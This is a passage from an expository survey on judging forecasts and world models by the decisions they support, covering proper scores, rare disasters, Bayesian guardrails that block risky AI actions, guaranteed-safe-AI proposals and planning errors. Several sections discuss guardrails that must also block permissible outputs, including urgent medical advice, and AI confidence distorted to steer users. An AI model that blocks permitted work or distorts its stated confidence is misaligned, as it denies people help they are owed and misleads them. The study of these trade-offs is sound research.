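The driver could get the same result without distorting the predictions by keeping the best-fitting line and taking the side road only when the predicted highway time exceeds 31 minutes. But no single threshold would work in a road network with thousands of possible routes, so distortion is easier to defend there, as it is for world models used in planning. Only the route planner needs the distorted predictions, though, and passengers can get their arrival times from a separate model. The distortion would be unnecessary if the model could fit the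 true curve.

If the model is of the right type, fitting it to improve decisions usually makes them worse. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of fitting a model. The ordinary method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The other picks the parameters that would have led to the lowest past costs. With enough data and a model class that contains the truth, ordinary fitting is better, in that its regret is no more likely to exceed any given amount. When the class does not contain the truth, fitting to past costs is better in the same sense.

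The bread shop from an earlier section should order the 0.75 quantile of demand. It can calculate this quantile by assuming demand follows a normal distribution and estimating the mean and spread from past demand, or it can pick the order that would have cost least in the past. If demand is normal and the record is long, the first method's expected excess cost is about a third lower because it makes fuller use of each day's exact demand. But if demand follows an exponential distribution, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones, a shop that assumes a normal distribution will order about 21% too much however long its record is, and its losses from unsold loaves and missed sales will be 2.7% higher than necessary. The second method gets closer to the best order as the record grows.

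Real models usually lie between these extremes. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting for the decision is better when the model is wrong enough, but ordinary fitting can make very large regrets rarer when the model is nearly right.

A model that cannot fit the truth also serves some users better than others, even if its developers train it on a proper score. Which users benefit depends on the score they choose. For example, temperature scaling cannot correct both of B's forecasts, whose true frequencies are 24% and 0.67%. It gives 32% and 0.09% when fitted to the log score, and 24% and 0.002% when fitted to the Brier score. A user with a threshold of 28% is better off with the Brier version, and one with a threshold of 0.05% is better off with the log version.

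### Rules that cannot be changed

Suppose an old frost alarm sounds only when the forecast reaches 50%, and nobody can reprogram it. A's forecasts never reach 50%, so a client with a 10% threshold who relies on the alarm never protects anything and pays 1,000. She could instead feed it inflated forecasts:

inflated odds = true odds × (1 − t)/t,

where t is her threshold. With t = 10%, this turns 10% into 50%, A's 30% into 79% and its 5% into 32%. The alarm now sounds for the right 200 cases, and she pays 600. Resetting the alarm to 10% would have had the same effect. For any single decision between two actions, inflating the forecast and lowering the threshold are interchangeable. An official who overstates the risk of a disaster to make people act is using the same substitution.

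Evolution may have biased human judgment in a similar way. *Error management theory*, which Haselton and Nettle (2006) set out in *The Paranoid Optimist*, predicts that natural selection favored a bias toward the less harmful error in uncertain judgments where the other error was much more harmful throughout our evolutionary past. A person who expects an approaching object to arrive sooner than it does loses a little by jumping out of the way early, whereas one who expects it to arrive later than it does may die.

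McKay and Efferson object that the theory needs to distinguish more clearly between biased behavior and biased belief. A person with accurate beliefs who weighs the costs correctly will jump early, so unequal costs explain the behavior without any error in belief. The theory's new claim is that the belief itself is biased and that this bias can be an advantage. McKay and Efferson argue that this claim requires a further assumption, that people's capacity to form accurate beliefs is limited.

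This criticism seems right, because a distorted belief does harm once someone uses it for a second decision. If the owner of the frost alarm also uses the inflated 79% for a decision with a threshold of 70%, she will act when the true risk is 30%. With an undistorted forecast and a separate threshold for each decision, she would get both right. An inherited bias also reflects the consequences that errors had for our ancestors, while a person who can adjust her threshold can respond to the consequences errors have for her now.

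### Other users and users who learn

Someone else may make the second decision. Suppose A displays 1.6% instead of 5% and 26% instead of 30% to help the client who overweights small probabilities. Another client reads probabilities correctly and has a threshold of 3%, because protection costs her 0.3 and an unprotected event costs 10. With honest forecasts, she would protect all 1,000 cases at a total cost of 300. With the distorted ones, she protects only 200 cases and her total cost is 460, made up of 60 for protection and 400 for 40 unprotected events.

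The distortion may stop helping even the client who benefits from it. If she learns that A's 1.6% really means 5%, she will again treat the risk as if it were 11% and go back to protecting everything. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's responses to advice stay the same, but people can quickly learn to correct for overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a symmetrical confidence scale (86%). The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers unusually well, so learning would probably take longer with most real advice.

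Disclosing miscalibration can also make people trust a predictor less than its accuracy warrants. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Participants then accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. They trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before, and the participants' own final accuracy did not clearly improve.

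Deliberately distorting a prediction is easiest to defend in an automatic system that uses the number for one known decision, where nobody can change the decision rule and the undistorted forecast stays on record. It is hardest to defend when people read the number as a probability, because the benefit may depend on their not knowing about the distortion. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use. Li, Yang and colleagues add that a company could adjust stated confidence in the same way to steer people toward choices that harm them.

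## Judging predictors of rare and very costly events

Comparing predictors by the losses that result from using them works only if the record contains some of the outcomes that matter. If the event is a disaster that almost never happens, even a long record may not contain one.

### A one-in-10,000 disaster

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every case. Protection costs 1 and an unprotected disaster costs 100,000, so the threshold for protecting is 1 in 100,000 and the user should always protect. The table compares the correct forecast with one 100 times too low and one 100 times too high. The last two columns show how much worse each forecast's expected score is than the correct forecast's.

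| Forecast | Action | Average cost per case | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | Protect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | Do nothing | 10 | 0.0000000098 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 100 | Protect | 1 | 0.000098 | 0.0095 |

The low forecast multiplies its user's costs by ten but hardly changes the Brier score. The high forecast doesn't raise this user's costs, yet its Brier penalty is 10,000 times as large, and even its log score penalty is 26 times as large. Given enough data, a bounded score for thresholds between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 would rank the low forecast last.

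Getting enough data is the harder problem. A test of 5,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the low forecast would have the best score under all of these rules, and its user would have paid nothing while the other two users paid 5,000 each. The test needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one disaster. A record without disasters would need about 300,000 cases to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below this user's threshold.

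### The forecaster's dilemma

Disasters are very informative, but if people judge forecasters only on the cases in which one occurred, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. The public often judges forecasters this way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) is named after this problem and introduces it with the example of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

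Two lines of algebra show why. If a forecaster believes that a disaster has probability q and reports r, the expected Brier scores are:

All cases: q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is lowest at r = q

Disasters only: q(1 − r)², which is lowest at r = 1

Scoring every case but giving disasters extra weight is also improper, as in the earlier example with a tenfold weight. If disasters get a weight of 100,000, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 gets the best expected score by reporting 91%.

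The dilemma also affects forecasts of amounts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone predicted the rush. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low on such days, because days selected for high demand are mostly days when demand turned out higher than anyone could have predicted.

Lerch and colleagues simulated three forecasters predicting outcomes whose variance was one third predictable. A skilled forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct distribution. An "extremist" also knew it but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The third always gave the long-run distribution. The scores are versions of the continuous ranked probability score used in the comparison of weather models.

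| Lower is better | Skilled | Long-run | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| Only the highest 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| All outcomes, weighted toward high levels | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |

A forecaster who habitually predicts extremes can outscore a more accurate one when forecasts are judged only on the highest outcomes. This doesn't happen if outcomes are predictable enough, so the problem is worst in fields such as earthquake forecasting, where even the best forecasts are weak.

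An evaluator can safely select cases by their forecast instead of their outcome. For example, she could take every case with a forecast risk above 1 in 1,000 and count how many disasters followed.

### Scores that emphasize extremes

The last row of the table uses a proper score that emphasizes extremes. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, the score for an outcome y is

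∫ w(z) × (F(z) − [1 if y ≤ z, otherwise 0])² dz.

For each level z, the squared term is the Brier score for the forecast that the outcome will stay at or below z. The weight w(z) can be zero below some high level, such as a flood height that would overtop a dam. Because the weights depend on z and not on the outcome, the total is a weighted sum of proper scores and is therefore proper. Days without a flood still count, so a forecaster who predicted a flood on one of those days gets a worse score.

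A weighted score measures the right thing, but it cannot make up for missing data. Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could tell a correct normal distribution from an incorrect, heavier-tailed one when the region of interest contained about five observations. The weighted scores did no better than the ordinary log score. In statistical theory, this is because the most powerful test when one of two forecasts is exactly right compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, which is very nearly what the log score does. Weighting is more useful when both forecasts are wrong and the one that is better overall is worse in the tail.

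Forecasts can be checked separately for calibration on extreme events. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows by example that ordinary calibration does not guarantee calibration on extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) divides the check into whether extreme events happen as often as forecast and whether they are as severe as forecast when they happen.

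### What scores cannot reveal

Proper scores cannot assess some properties of the tail, however they are weighted. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can have almost the same expected score but completely different tails.

The proof mixes the correct distribution with a small share of one that has a heavier tail. If that share is one in a million, the mixture gives every outcome at least 99.9999% of its correct probability, so its expected log score is worse by at most about 0.000001. But if losses under the heavier-tailed distribution average 100 million, the mixture's expected loss is about 100 higher. The same reasoning applies to the more dangerous mistake of leaving a real heavy tail out of the forecast, provided the scores are finite.

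A score also cannot reliably reward someone for correctly stating the largest possible loss. Suppose the largest loss is 10 under one distribution and 1,000 under another. Any mixture of the two has a largest loss of 1,000, however small the second one's share. Expected scores change gradually with that share. If the answer 10 has a better expected score than 1,000 under the first distribution, as it should, it will still have a better one when the second distribution's share is small enough, even though the correct answer is now 1,000.

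Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need something less extreme, such as the loss that only 1% of cases exceed, or the average loss in those cases. Proper scores can assess forecasts of that threshold alone, and forecasts of the average if the forecaster reports both. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even then, evaluating rare events can take very large samples. Beyond the range of the data, a forecast has to be justified by knowledge of what causes the losses.

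### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

The calculations so far use the same loss for every disaster. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) argues that success on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of good performance when losses vary in size. One of his examples is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall because a fall could be very large.

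Multiplying the probability of a loss above some level K by K itself understates the expected loss from such events. With a normal distribution, the shortfall becomes negligible as K rises. For many kinds of disaster, a better model is a *power law*, in which the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The true expected loss is then

α/(α − 1)

times the simple product, if α is above 1. The ratio is 1.5 when α is 3 and about 7.7 when α is 1.15.

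The loss in the threshold rule should be the average loss in a disaster. If 100,000 is only the smallest loss that counts as a disaster and α is 1.15, the average is about 770,000, and the threshold falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 770,000.

Taleb and two co-authors later applied this criticism to *superforecasting*, a research program that identifies and trains unusually accurate forecasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the program was never meant to estimate the tails of distributions. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would soon be resolved, and experts chose questions whose answers seemed to have a probability between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 of these, the program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Tetlock and colleagues concede that this advantage may disappear for very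 rare events, and that nobody knows at what probability this happens.

Their main counterargument is that precautions also depend on probabilities. Society cannot prepare for every imaginable disaster, so it has to judge which are likely enough to matter. They ask what a US president might have done differently in late 2019 if warning signs had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask in their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, whether refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. They add that a small error in a probability can mean an enormous error in the size of the loss. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, for example, a loss with half the probability of being exceeded is four times as large. They put α for pandemics well below 1, which would make the expected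 loss infinite if the number of victims had no limit.

The threshold rule answers the question about 15% and 17%. The change matters only to someone whose threshold lies between the two, while a rise from 1% to 10% would change many more decisions. Taleb is right that a good record on questions in the middle range is poor evidence of skill with disasters, and no evidence about their severity. But his mathematics does not make probabilities dispensable. The rejoinder's own formula for the expected loss above K is

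K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, with the integral running from K upward,

which consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities at different levels. The difficulty is that the formula needs them at every level, including those that no one has ever observed.

### Acting on an upper bound

When a user cannot tell from the data how likely a disaster is, they may prefer to act on an upper bound that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound for a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high.

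Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. The highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the right member's, so it is a safe upper bound. But the most far-fetched theory would then set the bound, so they exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible.

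To do this, they start with a prior probability for each theory and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in the power law.) The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory they keep.

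If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk. This is because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, and the theory stays on the list.

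An invented example shows how the bound differs from the best estimate:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 1 in a million |
| Middle | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimistic | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The best estimate is the average risk weighted by the theories' probabilities, about 1 in 9,100. If the true theory has a prior probability of 10% and the user accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.5%. All three theories then stay on the list and the bound is 1 in 100. If she sets α at 5% instead, the pessimistic theory drops out and the supposed upper bound is 1 in 10,000, which is lower than the best estimate.

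Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. With a small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the bound did about as well as blocking actions whose average estimated risk was too high. The test favored the average, though, because the simulation drew the true theory from the same prior that the agent used. A bound is more valuable when the prior might be badly wrong, provided the prior still gives the true theory some weight.

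The limit on risk per action also has to account for the number of actions. If the limit is 10%, 25 actions at that level have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### World models that include too much

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader approach in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The approach requires a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

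They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions, they write. This is weak evidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. Conditions can also change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

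A proof covers only the outcomes in the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to describe all relevant future effects and, if feasible, to "conservatively overapproximate" them. If the model includes impossible outcomes, a proof that none of its outcomes is harmful still covers everything that can really happen, but the proof doesn't cover any possible outcome that the model leaves out.

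This also reduces the need to predict people accurately. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier can check that the car is safe in each case. But a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do may hardly be able to move.

The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the total risk from model error below 1 in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, ε must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to learn models whose errors can be measured and whose predictions a verifier can analyze, but this is still a research program.

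### Keeping the bound apart from the best estimate

A proper score would penalize an upper bound if it were treated as a forecast, which it is not. Acting on the bound can also be expensive. Suppose protection against the disaster in the three-theory example costs 100 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 1 in 1,000. The best estimate is below that, so the user should not protect, and her expected loss is about 11. If she acts on the bound of 1 in 100, she pays 100 every time. That would be worthwhile if the pessimistic theory were true, since she would otherwise lose 1,000 on average, but she gives that theory a probability of only 1%. She pays the extra 89 for a guarantee that does not depend on the probabilities she gives the theories being right.

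Later work keeps the probability estimate separate from the threshold for acting on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and a guardrail that rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the predictor is meant to give the honest probability given its data, and the caution comes from the guardrail's limit and safety margins. Users can therefore change how cautious they are without distorting the forecast. The paper's safety argument covers predictors that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way, but not honest mistakes caused by too little data, which are the main difficulty with rare disasters.

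### The cost of false alarms

As with tornado warnings, frequent false alarms can be worth their cost. In the one-in-10,000 case, taking 10,000 precautions costs 10,000 and prevents an average loss of 100,000, even though 9,999 of them are unnecessary.

False alarms rise steeply for someone who wants to miss almost no real threats. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster about as accurate as the best in their tournaments, who would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases to catch half of the real threats, and in 90% of harmless cases to catch 99%. They also warn that without some way to dismiss implausible threats, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a new technology. Bengio and colleagues' work on upper bounds offers one way, a plausibility cutoff, but there is no limit on how much their bound might overstate a risk. No amount of data is guaranteed to rule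 out simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful.

For some rules, excessive blocking is unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether a language model's output breaks a rule, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often this would happen in practice. The paper adds that blocking can also create risks, as when a guardrail withholds urgent medical advice. Any comparison between taking precautions and doing nothing should include these risks. In the one-in-10,000 case, if each precaution had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally bad disaster, the average loss from taking it would rise from 1 to 11, slightly more than the average loss of 10 from doing nothing.

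## Choosing a world model for planning

A world model that supports a safety proof must include every possible outcome, but one that a robot uses for everyday planning can leave out a great deal and still lead to good actions. Developers usually compare world models by prediction error, which can lead them to choose the wrong one for planning, much as ranking by Brier score led to the wrong choice of A over B for a client with a 10% threshold.

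### How a planner uses a world model

A planner starts with a set of candidate actions or short action sequences. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and a cost function scores the prediction, for example by its distance from the goal. The planner chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. In *closed-loop* planning, it carries out part of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

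Suppose a delivery robot has to choose among three routes that really take 10, 11 and 14 minutes. Three world models predict the times:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Mean squared error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 11 | 14 | | | |
| Model that adds 10 minutes to every route | 20 | 21 | 24 | 100 | Route 1 | 0 |
| Model that takes 5 minutes off route 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8.3 | Route 3 | 4 |
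| Model that adds 5 minutes to route 3 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 8.3 | Route 1 | 0 |

The model that adds 10 minutes everywhere has by far the largest error, but the robot still picks the best route because the order of the routes stays the same. The model that takes 5 minutes off route 3 predicts the two good routes exactly, but its error leads the robot to choose route 3, which takes 4 minutes longer than the best route. Adding 5 minutes to route 3 instead would not change the robot's choice.

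A planner looks for low predicted costs, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Many planners also refine their candidates as they search, which can make the problem worse. The *cross-entropy method*, for example, might draw 300 random action sequences, keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draw the next 300 near those, and repeat. The search can drift toward actions unlike those in the training data, where, according to *CriticJEPA* (2026), predictions may be wrongly optimistic. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) reports an average squared forecast error of 31 for a planner's initial random candidates and 90 for its 20 best candidates after the search.

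More searching can produce a worse plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model and uses it to choose actions, have known about the gap between prediction and planning for years. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem: developers train the model to predict the next step but want good control, and the two are not reliably correlated. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what a model has to get right instead. Reinforcement learning estimates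 the value of a state by repeating a step called the Bellman update:

new value of a state = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a discount for delay. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. A model can then ignore anything that never affects those updates, such as the color of the walls. The more policies and functions the set includes, the fewer models qualify. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the training methods that followed, which share their aim with decision-focused learning.

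### A gridworld with known relevance

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters where a model makes errors. In their gridworld, an agent has to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a color that has no effect and objects that move at random.

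Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate settings for relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven neural networks. The same planner used each model to search every sequence of a few moves. They compared the models by total error and by *decision-relevant prediction error*:

average over predicted steps of Σ wⱼ × (predicted value of j − true value of j)²,

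where the weight wⱼ is zero for every irrelevant number. Total error is the same formula with equal weights on all 12.

Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Two of the noisy models had almost identical total errors and very different results:

| | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
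| Perfect dynamics | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Some of this result follows from the planner's design. The planner uses only the relevant numbers, so noise on the others cannot affect it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant facts by definition. The experiment adds a measurement of the effect's size and shows that small errors in the relevant numbers can be harmless. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so success stayed at 97% until the noise was large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell.

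The measure worked much worse on the seven neural networks. Neither kind of error ranked them correctly, and the network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Its developers had trained it without the irrelevant numbers, and its predictions drifted away from its training data.

A low average error can also hide a failure at one crucial event. Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it predicted that the agent would still lack the key after picking it up. The planner therefore found no way through the door, and the agent never reached the goal. As in the rare-disaster problem, the outcome that matters most hardly affects the average.

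Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Mistakenly including the color, which was irrelevant, weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because those models had similar noise on all six.

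Relevance also changes with the task. In a second task, the color showed which of two goals was real and which was a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the color to one with noise on a number that was irrelevant in both tasks. Both models had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the model with noise on the color fell to 82%, even though its total error was slightly lower, while the other stayed at 97%. The paper's abstract describes rankings as reversing, but in these figures a tie becomes a clear difference. A developer who does not yet know the tasks therefore has a reason to care about total error.

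### Errors that can reorder the candidates

Visual world models make it harder to list what is relevant. They usually turn each camera image into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and predict the embedding that will follow from an action. The planner then often chooses actions that minimize the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal image. Few of the numbers in an embedding have an obvious meaning, so a developer cannot simply pick out the relevant ones.

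Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, looked at the candidate plans instead. They took six released models, covering simulated tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block or moving a cube, and continued training each one in three ways, which gave 18 configurations. For each starting state, they kept 128 candidates from the end of the planner's search and ran them all in the simulator. This let them compare different models' choices from the same set of candidates, knowing how each candidate turned out.

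In the first set of tests, the extra training lowered prediction error in all 18 configurations but clearly improved the choice of action in only seven. Two configurations had the same 23% fall in error. In one, a block-pushing task, training closed half of the gap between the model's choices and those the planner would have made given the real outcomes. In the other, a cube-moving task, training changed 80% of the choices, but about as many got worse as got better.

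To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues define the *decision-relevant residual* (DRR). If candidate k has a predicted cost pₖ and a true cost cₖ, then

DRR = the lowest possible value, over all a > 0 and b, of the largest |a × pₖ + b − cₖ|.

Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the order unchanged. The DRR is the error that remains after the most favorable adjustment of this kind. It limits the regret:

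true cost of the chosen candidate − true cost of the best candidate ≤ 2 × DRR.

The chosen candidate still has the lowest predicted cost after the adjustment. Its true cost is at most one DRR above that prediction, and the best candidate's true cost is at most one DRR below its own prediction. The two true costs therefore differ by at most twice the DRR.

For the delivery robot, the model that adds 10 minutes to every route has a DRR of zero. The model that takes 5 minutes off route 3 has a DRR of 2, so its bound is 4 minutes, exactly what the robot loses. The model that adds 5 minutes to route 3 has the same squared error as the one that subtracts 5, but a DRR of only 0.3. Its bound of 0.6 minutes is smaller than the 1-minute difference between the two best routes, so the robot must choose the best route.

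Across the 18 configurations, the improvement in choices on new test cases had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the fall in an average version of the DRR and 0.61 with the fall in squared error. The difference is suggestive, but the configurations come from only six starting models. Lu and colleagues had planned in advance to test a simpler measure, how often the model orders two candidates correctly, which had a correlation of 0.73. The bound also applies to the planner's own cost, so a low DRR does not help if that cost poorly reflects the real task.

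### Shared errors in costs and in outcomes

Errors shared by all candidates make up much of the prediction error in practice. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that they accounted for about half of the squared error in its tests. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of visual model on four tasks, using 300 candidates from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared error was larger than the action-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the action-specific error improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

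A shared error is completely harmless only if it is in the costs. If every predicted stopping point is 2 centimeters too far to the left, the planner will choose a candidate that stops 2 centimeters to the right of the goal. This may help explain why Min and colleagues, in a separate test of another model, found that correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks. An evaluator should therefore measure how a shared error affects the choice before dismissing it.

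### Consensus selection

Errors specific to one candidate often differ between models, so a planner can reduce them by combining several. Suppose three models each take 5 minutes off a different one of the robot's routes. Averaging spreads these errors evenly across the routes, giving predictions of 8.3, 9.3 and 12.3 minutes, which are all 1.7 minutes too low but in the right order. If all three models had underestimated route 3, averaging would not have helped.

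The rule that Lu and colleagues propose uses three versions of the same released model, which differ only in the random seed of their extra training. It first puts their predictions on a common scale:

s = (predicted cost − that model's average over the candidates) / that model's standard deviation over the candidates.

The planner then chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

average of s over the models + β × standard deviation of s over the models.

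The second term penalizes candidates on which the models disagree. With β = 1, the rule chose better than a single model in 12 of the 18 configurations, but the median gain was only 1.6% of the gap between the starting model's choices and those based on real outcomes. Without the penalty, it chose better than a single model in 16 configurations, with a median gain of 2.2%. The benefit on these fixed candidates therefore comes from the averaging.

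The gains in closed-loop planning were small too. On one version of the block-pushing task, success was 88.0% before the extra training, 89.6% with a single newly trained model and 92.0% with the consensus rule. A single model with three times as many candidates reached 89.3%, so extra computing does not explain the improvement. But over the nine comparisons the researchers had registered in advance, the average gain was half a percentage point. The rule also takes about three times as long to run, which may be too slow for a fast-moving robot.

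### When the planning cost is at fault

The DRR shows how a model can have a lower average error without planning better. In one experiment, the least accurate model planned far better than the others. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a visual world model, on TwoRoom, a simulation in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. He compared the developers' released version with two he trained himself. The goal was a position that a recorded path had reached either 25 or 100 steps after the starting position.

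| | One-step error (1 = assuming nothing moves) | Success, 25 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |
| Random actions | | 18% | 2% |

For nearby goals, success rose with accuracy. For distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded far more often than the two others, which often finished farther from the goal than they had started. By Singh's figures, choosing by accuracy would have selected the second best of the three for distant goals, although he writes that it would have selected the worst. Each version comes from a single training run and each success rate from 50 trials. The least accurate version took in one video frame at a time and the others took in three, so accuracy may not explain the difference.

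In a later paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), he traced the failure to the planning cost. The predictions themselves held up well. Even 75 steps ahead, the corrected version's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. But the distance between two embeddings was a poor guide to the distance between the positions they represented:

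| True distance (the arena is about 190 units across) | 0–20 | 60–80 | 100–120 | 150–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between embeddings | 15.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 19.9 |

The cost barely changes beyond about 80 units from the goal, and it falls slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal can therefore lower its cost by moving farther away. The four versions of the model ranked in the same order on success with distant goals as on how well their cost tracked true distance.

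Singh then changed the cost but kept the corrected version's predictions. The new cost estimated positions from the embeddings and measured the distance between them, and success with distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. The least accurate version had reached 80% with the old cost, but he does not report its result with the new cost. A second cost, which estimated the number of steps between two images, raised success to 98%. The less accurate measure again produced better plans. It tracked straight-line distance less closely but assigned a higher cost to crossing the wall, which straight-line distance ignores.

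The second cost worked less well on the released version, where it reached only 34%, compared with 70% for estimated positions. That version's predicted embeddings differed more from the embeddings of real images, and the cost had at first been trained only on the latter. Training it on predicted embeddings as well did not fully solve the problem.

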